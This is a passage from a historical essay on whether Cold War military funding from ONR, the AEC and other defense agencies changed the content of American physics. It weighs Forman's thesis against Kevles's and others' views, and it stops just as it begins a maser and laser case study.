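# Did Cold War military funding reshape the content of American physics?

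## Who paid for American physics, and what "content" means

From 1945 until the late 1950s, the American armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, paid for nearly all the physics research in American universities. Historians call such support patronage, meaning money from a body with its own purposes, and they disagree about what it did to physics. The close ties between physics and the military were public knowledge at the time. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, the Yale physicists Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote that a great part of the country's physical research had had some connection with national security for fifteen years.

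By the historian Paul Forman's count, defense agencies supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, figures that Kaiser repeats in *Physics in the 20th Century* (2020). Forman argued in a 1987 essay, "Behind Quantum Electronics", that this money turned physics toward techniques and devices useful to the military while physicists believed they were still choosing their own problems. The historian Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990) that physicists and the state had used each other. He also doubted that there had ever been an undistorted physics for the military to distort.

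### Before 1940

Emanuel Piore, a physicist who helped run the Navy's research office after the Second World War, recalled in *Physics funding* (1981) that Washington spent a negligible amount on research in the early 1930s. Physics departments relied on university budgets, foundation grants and gifts. The largest outside source, according to Weiner's *Physics in the Great Depression* (1970), was the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity that gave $19 million between 1925 and 1932 to build up science departments at selected universities. Rockefeller money also paid for the National Research Fellowships, which from 1919 let new PhDs spend a year or two doing research at an American university.

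Some companies supported physics by running their own laboratories. *The Rise of American Corporate Science* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2021) describes how skilled scientists there did basic research of a kind now associated with universities. Karl Jansky first detected radio waves from space at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1931. Other companies gave facilities to universities. According to Berkeley Lab's history, Southern California Edison, an electric utility, built the high-voltage laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) where Charles Lauritsen accelerated particles.

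The Depression reduced all of this funding. By 1933–34 the physics department at the University of Illinois had half its former operating funds and no money for new equipment. Congress cut the research funds of government departments by 12.5 percent for 1932–33, and the National Bureau of Standards, the main government employer of physicists, lost 70 percent of its operating money in two years. Even before the war, Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and chairman of the new American Institute of Physics, asked for federal support to make up for the lost private money.

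Ernest Lawrence raised more money than most. Between 1931 and 1940 he raised $550,000 in money and equipment for a series of cyclotrons at Berkeley, machines that accelerate charged particles to high energy along a spiral path. *The Rad Lab* (2002), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), lists the donors as the state of California, the Macy and Rockefeller Foundations, industrial firms, the National Cancer Institute, and two New Deal agencies that paid technicians to work in the laboratory. These donors had purposes too. The Rockefeller Foundation decided in 1933 to concentrate on applying the methods of physics and chemistry to biology and medicine, and Lawrence began producing radioactive isotopes and neutron beams for medical use. In 1935 he admitted to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr that he did the biological work partly to bring in money for the rest of the laboratory, since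 it was "much easier to get funds for medical research". But he also believed in the work, and when doctors found that his mother had inoperable cancer, he had her treated with a colleague's X-ray tube.

Physicists were therefore used to fitting their plans to a patron's interests long before the Navy began funding them, but no earlier patron had paid for almost everything.

### Radar, the bomb and the wartime research office

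In June 1940 President Roosevelt appointed a National Defense Research Committee to organize research on the devices of warfare, and on June 28, 1941 he created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to mobilize science more widely. The engineer Vannevar Bush led the effort. *The Evolution of the Office of Naval Research* (1961), a history by naval reserve officers nicknamed the Bird Dogs, gives these dates.

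Much of the work stayed on or near university campuses. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which was separate from Lawrence's laboratory of the same name at Berkeley, developed microwave radar under Lee DuBridge. Caltech worked on rockets, Columbia on submarine detection, and Johns Hopkins on the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell when it comes near its target. A separate organization, the Army's Manhattan District, ran the atomic bomb project, and the University of California managed its laboratory at Los Alamos. Piore recalled that by the middle of 1942 almost no one was left in the universities to do physics unconnected with defense.

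According to the historical survey *Science after 1940* (1998), scientists had earlier solved the problems that officials brought to them, but under the wartime OSRD they judged for themselves which new weapons were feasible and took the lead in developing them. During the war, a generation of young physicists also learned to work in large teams with engineers, on budgets far larger than those of prewar departments.

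Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, followed four departments (Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford) and found that they began planning larger, more centralized research during the war. At Harvard, Edwin Kemble wrote in December 1944 that the department's old specialty, the spectra of atoms and molecules, now brought diminishing returns. He wanted to move into nuclear physics and solid-state physics, the study of matter in bulk, and to hire theorists who would work closely with the experimenters. His requests included $30,000 a year to run the cyclotron and $100,000 for an electronics building, and he told Harvard's president that national safety required more study of the science behind engineering. Kemble wrote before any of the postwar agencies existed, which counts against the simple story that Navy officers talked physicists out of their prewar problems, though the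 war had supplied several of his reasons.

### The postwar agencies

Bush had warned the services in 1944 that the OSRD would close when the war ended. In 1945, in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, he proposed a permanent civilian agency for basic research, meaning research with no specified device or mission in view. Congress argued over the plan for five years. The Democratic senator Harley Kilgore and his allies objected that a few scientists from elite universities had controlled the OSRD, and wanted an agency that spread money and authority more widely. Meanwhile, the military paid for research. In a report on the OSRD's last week, *Time* called the Army and Navy the scientists' new paymaster and listed Navy contracts of $600,000 with MIT, $350,000 with Chicago and $280,000 with Caltech.

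The Office of Naval Research (ONR) came first. The Bird Dogs had drawn up a plan for it by November 1943, at first because they worried that the Navy would lose its civilian scientists. One of their superiors, Vice Admiral Harold Bowen, wanted the office to develop nuclear propulsion for ships, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Naval Research, United States*. The plan for keeping ties with the universities won and became law on August 1, 1946 as *Public Law 588*, which also provided for a Naval Research Advisory Committee. The law gave future naval power and national security as the reasons for encouraging research. In *Investment in Basic Research* (1948), Piore added a more practical reason, that the wartime draft had cost the country one or two generations of graduate students and the Navy needed technical people. By then the division he directed was spending about $20 million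 a year on some 500 projects in the physical sciences.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the same year to take over the Manhattan District. Besides producing weapons, the AEC became the main funder of large accelerators. It supported Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley and Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which a corporation of nine universities ran for unclassified research. It shared the cost of many university machines with ONR, and in the early years it used ONR's staff to distribute some of its research money.

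Similar legislation let the Army and the Air Force support research, and each set up an office to work with universities, though their interest in basic research varied. Physics Today's *How the military responded to the laser* cites documents from two of these offices, the Army's Office of Ordnance Research and the Air Force's Office of Aerospace Research. The three services often funded research through joint contracts, which supported the Columbia Radiation Laboratory, applied physics at Harvard, and MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. The MIT laboratory took over people and problems from the wartime radar laboratory and received about $600,000 a year from ONR and the Army.

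The Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. ARPA began with space technology. When the new civilian space agency, NASA, took that over, ARPA turned to more general research in universities. Its grants were about ten times the size of those from the National Science Foundation and went mostly to a few promising young professors at elite institutions.

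The National Science Foundation (NSF) was what remained of Bush's proposal. Congress founded it in 1950 to support the general health of American science, with no military mission. Its budget stayed modest until Sputnik, so for most of the period that Forman and Kevles argue about, nearly all of the several agencies a university physicist could apply to had an interest in weapons. Piore (1954), in *Some Thoughts on Federal Science*, told the American Physical Society that the real dangers to science were uniform methods of support and dependence on a single source. Whether physics had escaped the second danger depends on whether the Navy, the Army, the Air Force and the AEC count as one source or four. They had separate staffs and preferences, so one might fund a project that another had turned down. But they shared a stake in national defense, and Forman's figures treat them as one.

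### How a university contract worked

A physicist who wanted Navy money needed a proposal endorsed by his university, and the contract was between the Navy and the university. In the winter of 1945 Captain Robert Conrad, who toured the leading universities for the Navy, found that many scientists wanted to forget the Navy and return to their old pursuits. He and the Navy's lawyers won them over with a new form of agreement. Each university would have one overall contract, and the two sides could add a "task order" for each new project. The agreement allowed the work to be basic, unclassified and open to publication. Harvard, Chicago, California, Caltech and MIT soon accepted. The Office of Naval Research's *Records Overview for Researchers* dates the office's first use of grants, as an alternative to contracts, to 1959.

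In 1948 Piore described how ONR chose projects. Each proposal went to one of eight branch heads, civilian scientists with research experience in the field, who consulted experts inside and outside the Navy and recommended the best projects to an executive committee. That committee advised the Chief of Naval Research, who approved the contract. ONR received about three times as many worthwhile proposals as it could fund. The staff weighed the project's scientific merit, the investigators' ability, the training it offered to young men, the university's background in the subject, and the project's possible effect on the Navy's present and future needs. Outside nuclear physics, with its big machines, the average project received about $20,000 a year.

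Once the work was under way, the physicist hired students, bought equipment, published in the ordinary journals and sent reports to the sponsor. ONR occasionally held conferences for its investigators on subjects such as spectroscopy and polymers. Representatives of the three services visited the laboratories they jointly supported and discussed what Piore later called the "content and quality" of the research. Because projects ran on annual budgets, a physicist who wanted to continue had to keep the sponsoring office satisfied.

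If at any stage the investigator or the Navy thought that part of a project needed to be classified, they and the university decided whether to continue it on campus under security rules or move it to a naval or commercial laboratory. In 1948, only three of the 500 university projects in Piore's division were classified. That count leaves out other agencies and the years after the Korean War began in 1950, but it makes it unlikely that the Navy altered physics through censorship in the program's early years.

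ONR could also influence research through how it divided money among fields and who judged the proposals. It set each field's share before choosing among proposals, so a good proposal had worse odds in a neglected field than in a favored one. In 1947–48 nuclear physics received 30 percent of the division's funds, all other physics 15 percent and electronics 11 percent. Committees of the National Research Council, a civilian body, reviewed proposals in pure mathematics, while scientists in naval bureaus and laboratories reviewed those in electronics, where the Navy had its own expertise. Piore recalled that in the early days, grants to individuals depended on the personal judgment of the officer in charge after informal talks with physicists.

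The Navy's needs set only a loose limit on the physics it could fund. Piore told the physicists in 1954 that ONR supported subjects for which the Navy had to take almost national responsibility, such as oceanography, and subjects important to both the Navy and others, such as solid-state physics. It also kept what he called "listening posts", contacts with imaginative people in fields of no evident naval use. An officer could justify almost any good physics as a listening post, and Congress did not require a direct link to a military function until 1969.

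The test was flexible, but it could still change the research done in a field. Low-temperature physics had grown after the war partly because federal money bought laboratories a new machine for making liquid helium, designed by Samuel Collins at MIT. ONR later stopped supporting the subject in its own right, on the understanding that the NSF would take over, but kept funding low-temperature work as part of solid-state physics. Nobody ordered physicists to change topics, but those who hoped to keep Navy money now had reason to study solids at low temperatures.

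A physicist could also adjust before anyone asked by proposing what he expected the sponsor to like, as Lawrence had done with medicine. Such adjustments leave little trace in the files, so the records of accepted and rejected proposals cannot show how much influence sponsors had.

In 1948, when Piore was directing the ONR program and had every reason to praise it, he wrote that ONR had shown that federal support need not limit scientists' freedom in any way, provided that the agency dealt only with research. In 1981 he wrote that all the federal agencies had had "a profound impact on the content of research", and mentioned geophysics, which grew because the government needed to detect underground nuclear tests, and the materials laboratories that the Defense Department set up at universities. Both statements can be true, since a physicist may be entirely free within a project and still work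 in a field that grew because a patron wanted it to.

### Six meanings of "content"

People who say that money changed the content of physics may have any of several things in mind:

- The amount of physics: how many people do it, and with how much money. The Navy's physical sciences program alone involved about 1,800 senior investigators and 2,000 graduate students in 1948.
- The choice of problems, as when Harvard's physicists planned to leave atomic spectra for nuclei and solids.
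- Methods and instruments. At MIT the Research Laboratory of Electronics built an electron accelerator powered by magnetrons, the tubes that had produced the microwaves for wartime radar.
- The style of theory: whether theorists look for general principles, for example, or for calculations that an experimenter or engineer can use.
- Who is trained, and for what. During the war 5,000 students passed through Harvard's introductory course in electronics for radar, and the department expected many of them to come back for more physics.
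- The truth of the results. Lauritsen and William Fowler measured the energy levels of light nuclei at Caltech with ONR money, and the levels would have been the same if a foundation had paid.

The dispute between Forman and Kevles is about the choice of problems, methods and instruments, and the style of theory. Neither claims that military money made the results false. They agree that physics grew enormously, which complicates any comparison, because a field can gain a great deal of work on military devices without losing any of its old work on other questions. Training is indirectly part of the dispute, because students learn from their teachers which problems are worth solving and which methods count as good physics, and they may carry those habits into work that no military agency pays for.

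## Forman's argument, premise by premise

Forman's 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics" is an 81-page study of the years 1940 to 1960. This section relies on three later historians' descriptions of parts of it and takes its quotations of Forman from them. Kaiser (2020), in a lecture at MIT, went through Forman's numbers. Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, a history of plasma physics, summarized his claims about particular fields. Wang (1995), in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, quoted his verdict on the physicists.

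Historians usually use "the Forman thesis" to mean an earlier claim, from his 1971 essay on Weimar Germany, that German physicists gave up strict causality partly to suit a public hostile to it, before quantum mechanics gave them a physical reason to. That claim is about how general culture influenced physicists' interpretation of nature. It is independent of the 1987 article's argument about how money influenced what they worked on, so either could be true without the other.

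The 1987 argument has four premises:

1. Money for basic physics research grew about 25-fold in fifteen years, and almost all the money for physics research in universities came from defense agencies.
2. Those agencies chose what to support by its usefulness to the military.
3. With their support, physics moved toward techniques, instruments and devices.
4. Physicists went on believing that they chose their own problems.

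Forman concluded that American physicists were "far more used by rather than using American society". According to an essay in the web magazine Berfrois, he used the word "distorting" for the effect of military funding on research, and historians were still arguing over it more than twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. He could quantify only one of his four premises, the one about money. He inferred the others from particular fields and from what officials and physicists did and wrote.

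### Counting the money

According to Kaiser, Forman counted nearly everything countable about American physicists. Membership of the American Physical Society, for example, began to grow exponentially during the Second World War and kept growing afterward. Forman concentrated on funding for basic research, which in the United States grew 25-fold between the eve of the war and the early 1950s, an average of about 24 percent a year.

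Defense agencies supplied 96 percent of academic physics money in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Kaiser finds this rise even more interesting than the high level. The civilian share halved even though the NSF, a new civilian source of funding, was founded between those years.

Civilian funding probably grew in dollars even as its share fell from 4 percent in 1949 to 2 percent in 1954. If the total grew over that period at its average rate for the whole fifteen years, it nearly tripled, and civilian funding rose by about half. But the 1954 total was 25 times the prewar one, so 2 percent of it was only half the prewar total, nearly all of which had been civilian. If Forman's growth curve and his percentages cover the same funds, as Kaiser's lecture implies, then universities, foundations and companies were spending less on physics research in the early 1950s than in the late 1930s. Military money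 had partly replaced these sources, and a physicist who wanted nothing to do with the Pentagon had less civilian money to draw on than his teachers had.

The percentages depend on counting the AEC as a defense agency, a choice that matters most for nuclear and particle physics. Wang writes that ONR had a monopoly on government funding for nuclear physics just after the war, but that the AEC began to compete with it in the late 1940s and dominated high-energy physics by the mid-1950s. Whether funding for high-energy physics in 1954 was military therefore depends almost entirely on how one classifies the AEC.

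These figures show who paid for the research, but not whether the money changed its content, since they would be the same if every physicist had spent it on the problems he was already working on in 1939.

### What the agencies wanted

Officials said openly that they supported physics because it would be useful to them. Piore, by then ONR's chief scientist, wrote in Physics Today (1954) that his office had cut its support in some fields and raised it in others after discussions with the NSF. He suggested that even the "listening posts" might in the end have "the maximum impact on future Navy technology". The AEC's director of research told the American Physical Society, in an address printed in Physics Today (1953), that the purpose of his program was to strengthen the science underlying atomic-energy technology. Some projects tested whether a particular process or device would work, but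 many were basic studies, which he justified by "the academic principle that what is unknown should be investigated".

The agencies also wanted trained people, whatever they had trained on. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, quotes a July 1951 memo in which the AEC based the number of particle accelerators the country needed on the number of physicists eager to use one. At an average of five physicists per machine, N nuclear physicists would need N/5 accelerators, which meant two new ones a year for as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same. In 1948 the AEC's scientific advisers had argued that research required only one accelerator in the billion-volt class. The AEC overruled them and built two, to avoid hurting physicists' morale. Henry Smyth, a physicist and AEC commissioner, called scientific manpower a "tool of war" in 1950 and wanted the country to stockpile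 and ration it. In 1953, three quarters of the new physics PhDs whom the AEC had supported took jobs with the AEC.

The AEC cited competition with the Soviet Union as a reason when it asked Congress for accelerators. According to Wang, the agency under Lewis Strauss, its chairman from 1953, always justified this spending by the Cold War. By 1954 it was planning to pay for one large accelerator a year, and in 1956 it decided to build one at its Argonne laboratory near Chicago to keep the United States ahead in accelerator energy.

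These are all national-security purposes, but they affect research differently. An office that wants a better radar tube will pay for work on tubes. An office that wants a reserve of nuclear physicists will pay for almost any nuclear physics, and one that wants to beat the Soviets to higher energies will pay for big machines whatever physicists find with them. If "military usefulness" covers all these purposes, Forman's premise is true of nearly every contract, but we can infer little from it about which problems physicists took up. Limiting the term to usefulness for weapons and equipment would make the premise much more informative, but the AEC's accelerators would then be hard to include.

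General statements by officials cannot settle how often the narrow sense applied, because each official chose reasons to suit his audience. Piore and the AEC's research director were talking to physicists, and Strauss to congressmen. How the agencies divided their budgets among fields is better evidence. ONR's decision to cut funding for some fields and raise it for others supports Forman, because ONR had sorted its program by how closely each field mattered to the Navy's needs.

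### DuBridge and the crumbs

Forman quoted Lee DuBridge, who had run the wartime radar laboratory at MIT and later became president of Caltech. DuBridge objected to basic research having to live "from the crumbs that fall from the table of a weapon development program". He meant that the government paid for weapons, and basic research got whatever was left over or whatever a laboratory could attach to a weapons project. The amount of basic research would then depend on the size of the weapons program, and a sponsor could end the research without considering its merits.

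*Education*, a Time article on pure science that quotes DuBridge, reports that the government then spent $2 billion a year on science, of which about one dollar in twenty went to pure science. This fits with Forman's 96 percent, because university physicists got almost all their research money from agencies for which it was a minor expense.

DuBridge (1955), in *The American Scientist*, a lecture he gave at Yale that March, explained his worry in more detail. Before 1940, he said, basic science in American universities had lived in "respectably independent poverty". It had since lost most of the poverty, and he thought it was still uncertain whether it would keep the independence. If military value were the only reason for supporting science, he expected four kinds of trouble:

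- Agencies would neglect research with no clear military relevance, and vastly important areas of science would suffer.
- When defense budgets shrank, the services would protect their fighting strength and cut research by more than its share.
- Military work would bring secrecy into basic science.
- People would misunderstand basic research, since nobody can foresee the practical uses of something that nobody has yet discovered.

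DuBridge's point about neglected research is close to the thesis Forman published 32 years later. But DuBridge warned of what would happen under a certain condition, while Forman claimed that it had happened. DuBridge's remedy was for other agencies to spend more on science, not for the services to spend less. He admired the way most military agencies supported basic research, and he had worked on defense problems for fifteen years without a break.

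DuBridge's remark about crumbs is good evidence that basic research depended on weapons money, but weaker evidence that the research changed. A sponsor may not care how its leftover money is used, so a laboratory funded this way might have been free to do any physics it could afford. To get from the remark to Forman's conclusion, one has to add that physicists took up problems close enough to a weapons program to share its money and equipment.

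### From problems to devices

According to Weisel, Forman argued that military money and secrecy requirements had profoundly affected many specialties in quantum electronics, solid-state physics and laser research. Quantum electronics is the physics and engineering of devices, such as masers and lasers, that use the energy levels of atoms, molecules and solids to generate or amplify radiation. The field took its name from a conference held in September 1959 at the Navy's request. Scientists at the Office of Naval Research believed that work on quantum resonances, the sharply defined frequencies at which atoms and molecules absorb and emit radiation, was revolutionizing microwave technology. They asked Charles Townes, the Columbia physicist who had led the invention of the maser, to organize a meeting on the technological uses of that work. His committee named the meeting "Quantum Electronics–Resonance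 Phenomena". Physics Today later described the name as underlining the subject's position on the border between physics and engineering.

The claim that physics moved toward devices is central to Forman's thesis, and it is the hardest premise to measure. That would require sorting physicists' work by problem and method, year by year, and showing that devices took a growing share. Forman argued instead from fields with strong military ties. Evidence from these fields can show that military sponsors shaped quantum electronics, but it cannot show how much of American physics changed in the same way, and it leaves open what those physicists would have done without military funding.

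Growth in device work also does not prove a loss to other physics. White (1950), in *Research and National Security*, described how such a loss could happen. The people most in demand for specific applied projects, he wrote, were very often those best prepared to contribute to fundamental research. Training a physicist takes much longer than enlarging a budget, so in the short run new projects had to compete for the same small group. Phelps and Pollard estimated in 1956 that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours since 1941 had gone to matters related to national security, which suggests that the competition was serious. But their estimate includes the war years, and their phrase "related in one way or another" could cover a great deal of ordinary physics.

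There is a clear example of Forman's point about secrecy in plasma physics, the study of ionized gases and Weisel's own subject. The AEC kept its program on controlled nuclear fusion secret from 1951 to 1958, partly because a working reactor could have produced material for bombs and partly because Strauss wanted to keep information from the Soviet and British programs. In 1955 four theorists at Princeton presented a general method, now called the energy principle, for testing whether a magnetic field could hold a plasma stably. They could present it only at secret meetings and did not publish it openly for three years. So secrecy reached some basic theory, although hardly any of the Navy's university projects had been classified in 1948.

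Plasma physics also allows a better test than Forman's cases do, because its main patron's support rose and fell. Fusion researchers had generous funding in the 1950s and 1970s, and much less in the decade after each. Weisel found that plasma physicists' idea of basic research changed with their funding. When money was scarce, they described their subject as the study of all plasmas, whether in stars, space, industry or the laboratory. When fusion money was plentiful, they concentrated on the extreme conditions a reactor would need, and research on cooler plasmas suffered. In 1995 Francis Chen, a plasma physicist who had left a well-funded laser group to work on low-temperature plasmas, complained that colleagues in the established areas thought such plasmas "devoid of elegance".

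The same agency funded the field throughout, but the amount of funding changed, so Weisel could compare the field at different funding levels. The comparison is evidence that one dominant agency with a mission can redirect what a community of physicists regards as basic. However, this agency's mission was mostly electric power, and its interest in weapons was secondary. Weisel also warns against concluding that the agency determined the scientific content of the work, since the physicists were solving real problems about plasmas in both periods.

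Some work is hard to classify even in hindsight. By the mid-1950s Stanford's physicists had built four linear accelerators, machines that drive electrons to high energy in a straight line, and ONR had paid for all of them. Judged by how the physicists used their time, the project fits Forman's premise, because they worked for years on an instrument at the Navy's expense. But Robert Hofstadter used the third machine to study how electrons scatter from atomic nuclei, work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1961.

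### Leslie on MIT and Stanford

The most detailed support for Forman came from the historian Stuart Leslie, whose study of military-sponsored research at Stanford had appeared in the same journal issue as "Behind Quantum Electronics". Leslie's book *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) follows MIT and Stanford through the postwar decades. Weisel reports that Leslie began the book with Senator J. William Fulbright's idea of a "military-industrial-academic complex" and concluded that this alliance had a strong and harmful influence on university research. Leslie described MIT by the 1950s as "a university polarized around the military".

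The essay *Science policy and the Cold War* quotes Leslie at length on how this came about. Defense agencies added very large sums for applied and classified research to universities' existing contracts, and they set up new laboratories for universities to manage. MIT ran Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on air defense. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an offshoot of Berkeley, designed nuclear weapons. Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory worked on military communications and on electronic countermeasures, which interfere with an enemy's radar and radio. Together, the MIT and Stanford laboratories Leslie studied spent tens of millions of dollars and involved thousands of scientists and graduate students in work on radio, computing, materials, aviation and weaponry.

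Leslie compared this with the Victorian period, when steam power and the submarine telegraph set the research programs of British scientists and engineers. In his view, military technology did the same for postwar Americans, determining what they studied, what they built and where they went to work afterward.

He found the effect in teaching too. MIT used the defense money to build highly regarded engineering programs that succeeded financially and intellectually. But he thought the drawback was that the needs of the national security state had set the pattern for engineering education, "organizationally and conceptually". He meant that those needs shaped both how the university arranged its programs and which ideas students learned to treat as central. This goes further than Forman's funding figures, because students taught this way could carry the habits into jobs with no military connection.

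Leslie's evidence only partly applies to the content of physics. MIT and Stanford were among the universities closest to the military, so they show how strong the influence could get, and a state college with two small Navy contracts might look quite different. Also, much of the work he described was engineering, or was done in separate laboratories with their own staffs. A university could manage a weapons laboratory while its physics department kept working on the same problems as before. The department would be affected if its professors consulted at the laboratory and its students took jobs there, and Leslie's remarks about where people went to work suggest that many did.

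The historian Roger Geiger objected that both Leslie and Forman exaggerated the harm. According to *Science policy and the Cold War*, Leslie's basic caution was that military priorities almost guaranteed that research would go in directions a more traditional university would not have chosen. Leslie's two cases cannot show what such universities would have studied, because those universities never existed.

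### The illusion of autonomy

Wang quotes Forman as arguing that American physicists doing basic research for the military enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy". The phrase implies both that these physicists believed they were autonomous and that they were wrong.

There is good evidence that many physicists felt free. In April 1957 Stanford proposed a two-mile-long accelerator that would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. According to Wang, the proposal offered little to justify the expense beyond the machine's unique value to high-energy physics. The physicists seem to have assumed that the government would pay for large accelerators for their own sake. They sent the proposal to the AEC, the Defense Department and the NSF together, but privately preferred ONR, which tended to leave universities more autonomy. Other scientists complained of the AEC's micromanagement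 and red tape.

Officials, meanwhile, had to give other reasons for building accelerators. When President Eisenhower noticed accelerators in the Defense Department's budget, he asked why the military was involved in such basic research. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, who reviewed the Stanford proposal for the White House, recommended it for its scientific merit and its value to national prestige. In 1959 Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million to build the Stanford machine.

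Forman could point to this as an example of his thesis, since the physicists believed they were pursuing a question about matter while their government was buying a demonstration of American superiority. But the physicists also got the machine they had designed, for the experiments they wanted to do. Kevles and others would say that both parties used each other.

Not every physicist was under an illusion. DuBridge knew where the money came from and why, and listed in public the ways it might damage science. Phelps and Pollard were equally plain. So if there was an illusion, it must have been about what the patron was doing to the physicists' work, rather than about the patron itself. Forman accuses them of this in his harshest sentence. Kaiser's lecture slides quote him as writing that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". Kaiser then uses a few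 bracketed words of his own to join this to a second fragment, that the work had "merely instrumental significance to their military patrons". In the lecture Kaiser adds that Forman "says they sold out", but that seems to be Kaiser's paraphrase.

"Pretended" fits oddly with "illusion", since someone under an illusion believes it and so isn't pretending. Forman may have been using "pretend" in its older sense of laying claim to something. He would then be accusing physicists of claiming too much for their work, whether or not they knew it.

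Whether physicists claimed too much when they called their Navy-funded work fundamental depends on what counts as fundamental. Weisel distinguishes two conceptions of basic physics. In particle physics and cosmology, it is the search for the ultimate constituents of matter and the origin of the universe. In fields such as solid-state and plasma physics, it means finding out how a certain kind of matter behaves and explaining that behavior with known laws. By the standard of particle physics, much of what the Navy paid for was never fundamental, and a physicist who called it so was deceiving himself or others. But a solid-state physicist would count a careful study of how a crystal responds to microwaves as basic research, even if the Navy wanted the crystal for an amplifier. Forman's charge depends on the stricter standard, and solid-state physicists had reasons for rejecting it that had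 nothing to do with pleasing the military.

Weisel excuses the physicists only in part. He points out that historians who accept whatever definition of basic research a community uses will always find that scientists and patrons agreed. Plasma physicists redefined basic research each time their funding changed, so their agreement with their patrons was partly a result of the patrons' influence.

Kaiser criticizes Forman's analysis on different grounds, calling it "one-dimensional", a kind of "dollar determinism". He accepts that the money had an effect, but he thinks Forman fails to explain how it worked through universities' decisions about what to build with it, whom to admit and how to teach them. On his view, two departments with the same Navy contract could end up doing rather different physics, and the national defense share of funding would not show the difference.

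## Masers and lasers as the test case

Forman took his main examples from quantum electronics and related fields, so if military money changed the content of physics anywhere, it should have changed the work on masers and lasers. Historians have studied these devices closely enough to ask who suggested the work, who paid for it, and whether the sponsor's needs affected the result for most of the steps between wartime radar and the laser.

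### Stimulated emission and the resonant cavity

An atom or molecule can have only certain energies, which physicists call its energy levels. To rise from a lower level with energy E₁ to a higher one with energy E₂, it must take in a fixed amount of energy, and it gives out the same amount when it falls back. If the energy comes or goes as radiation, the frequency ν of the radiation satisfies

hν = E₂ − E₁,

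where h is Planck's constant.

Albert Einstein showed in 1916 and 1917 that radiation and matter exchange energy in three ways. A molecule in a lower energy level can absorb passing radiation and rise to a higher one. A molecule in the higher level can fall at a random moment and emit radiation in a random direction. Passing radiation of the right frequency can also make a molecule in the higher level fall and emit radiation that travels in the same direction as the passing wave and in step with it. Masers and lasers depend on this last process, called stimulated emission.

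Stimulated emission strengthens a wave and absorption weakens it. For a simple pair of levels, Einstein found that a wave is as likely to stimulate an upper-level molecule as a lower-level molecule is to absorb it, so the outcome depends on how many molecules are in each level. If there are N₁ molecules per unit volume in the lower level and N₂ in the upper, the intensity I of the wave changes with distance z according to

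dI/dz = σ(N₂ − N₁)I,

where σ measures how strongly each molecule responds. The wave grows only if N₂ is larger than N₁. In ordinary matter at temperature T it never is, because N₂/N₁ = e^(−hν/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. In ammonia gas at room temperature, for the pair of levels that the first maser relied on, there are about 996 molecules in the upper level for every 1,000 in the lower. For levels far enough apart to emit red light, the upper one is practically empty. Anyone who wants to amplify a wave must therefore create a "population inversion", with more molecules in the upper level than in the lower, either by removing lower-level molecules or by pumping energy into the material.

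Even then, a single pass through the molecules usually amplifies a wave only slightly. A resonant cavity, which can be a metal box or a pair of facing mirrors, sends the wave back through them repeatedly. The wave gains energy on each trip and loses some in the walls. If it gains 3 percent a trip and loses 2 percent, it keeps growing, and it can start from the faint radiation that the molecules emit spontaneously, with no outside signal. It stops growing when it empties the upper level about as fast as new excited molecules arrive, a condition called saturation. If the gain is too small to cover the losses, the device can only amplify outside signals. Above that threshold, it becomes a source of radiation, producing microwaves in a maser and light in a laser.

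Physicists had most of the ingredients for masers and lasers before the Second World War. Experimenters confirmed stimulated emission in the 1920s. According to Hecht's *The Discovery of the Laser*, the Russian physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed in 1939 to amplify light with it, but did not pursue the idea at the time. In *Convergence in Cold War Physics*, da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2020) think the maser became possible only after the war, when physicists had worked on large military projects and had radar technology and military money.

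### Radar and the Columbia laboratory

Radar with a shorter wavelength gives a sharper picture and needs a smaller antenna. British scientists built 10-centimeter sets early in World War II, and American scientists followed with 3-centimeter sets. *Amazing Light*, in Invention & Technology, reports that when the Americans tried 1.25 centimeters, the range fell from 75–100 miles to about 15, apparently because water vapor in the air was absorbing the waves. The military urgently needed to know which wavelengths water absorbed.

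After the war, physicists studied how other molecules absorb microwaves, out of scientific interest. The government was selling surplus radar parts cheaply, and radar tubes were more than powerful enough to measure the absorption of a gas. One pioneer of this field, microwave spectroscopy, knew of a single prewar paper on it, but counted at least a hundred between the end of the war and 1948. Forman wrote that radar created the field "in every sense." The military had asked the original question and paid for the equipment, but physicists were now using that equipment to answer their own questions. Their measurements also led theorists to improve quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, which had no obvious use in radar.

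Charles Townes had designed radar bombing systems at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the war. According to *Charles Townes*, the American Institute of Physics' summary of an interview with him, he tried to persuade Bell to take up microwave spectroscopy before he accepted an offer from Isidor Rabi at Columbia. He moved there in 1948 and from 1950 to 1952 directed the Columbia Radiation Laboratory, one of the former wartime radar laboratories that the three services had supported jointly since 1946.

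By then the military and spectroscopists both wanted a source of waves a few millimeters long. The historian Joan Bromberg, whose account da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov summarize, says the military wanted compact sources to make missiles and radar sets lighter and short-range communications harder to overhear. Spectroscopists wanted them because many important molecules absorb most strongly at these wavelengths. The existing tubes had to be about as small as the waves they produced, which made them hard to build and harder to cool.

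In 1950 the Office of Naval Research asked Townes to gather a small committee of experts on the problem of getting shorter waves. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Townes described the committee as one more step in his own long effort to get such waves for studying molecules. The same device would have served both the Navy and the spectroscopists, so we cannot tell from the choice of problem alone whose purpose Townes was serving.

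### The ammonia maser

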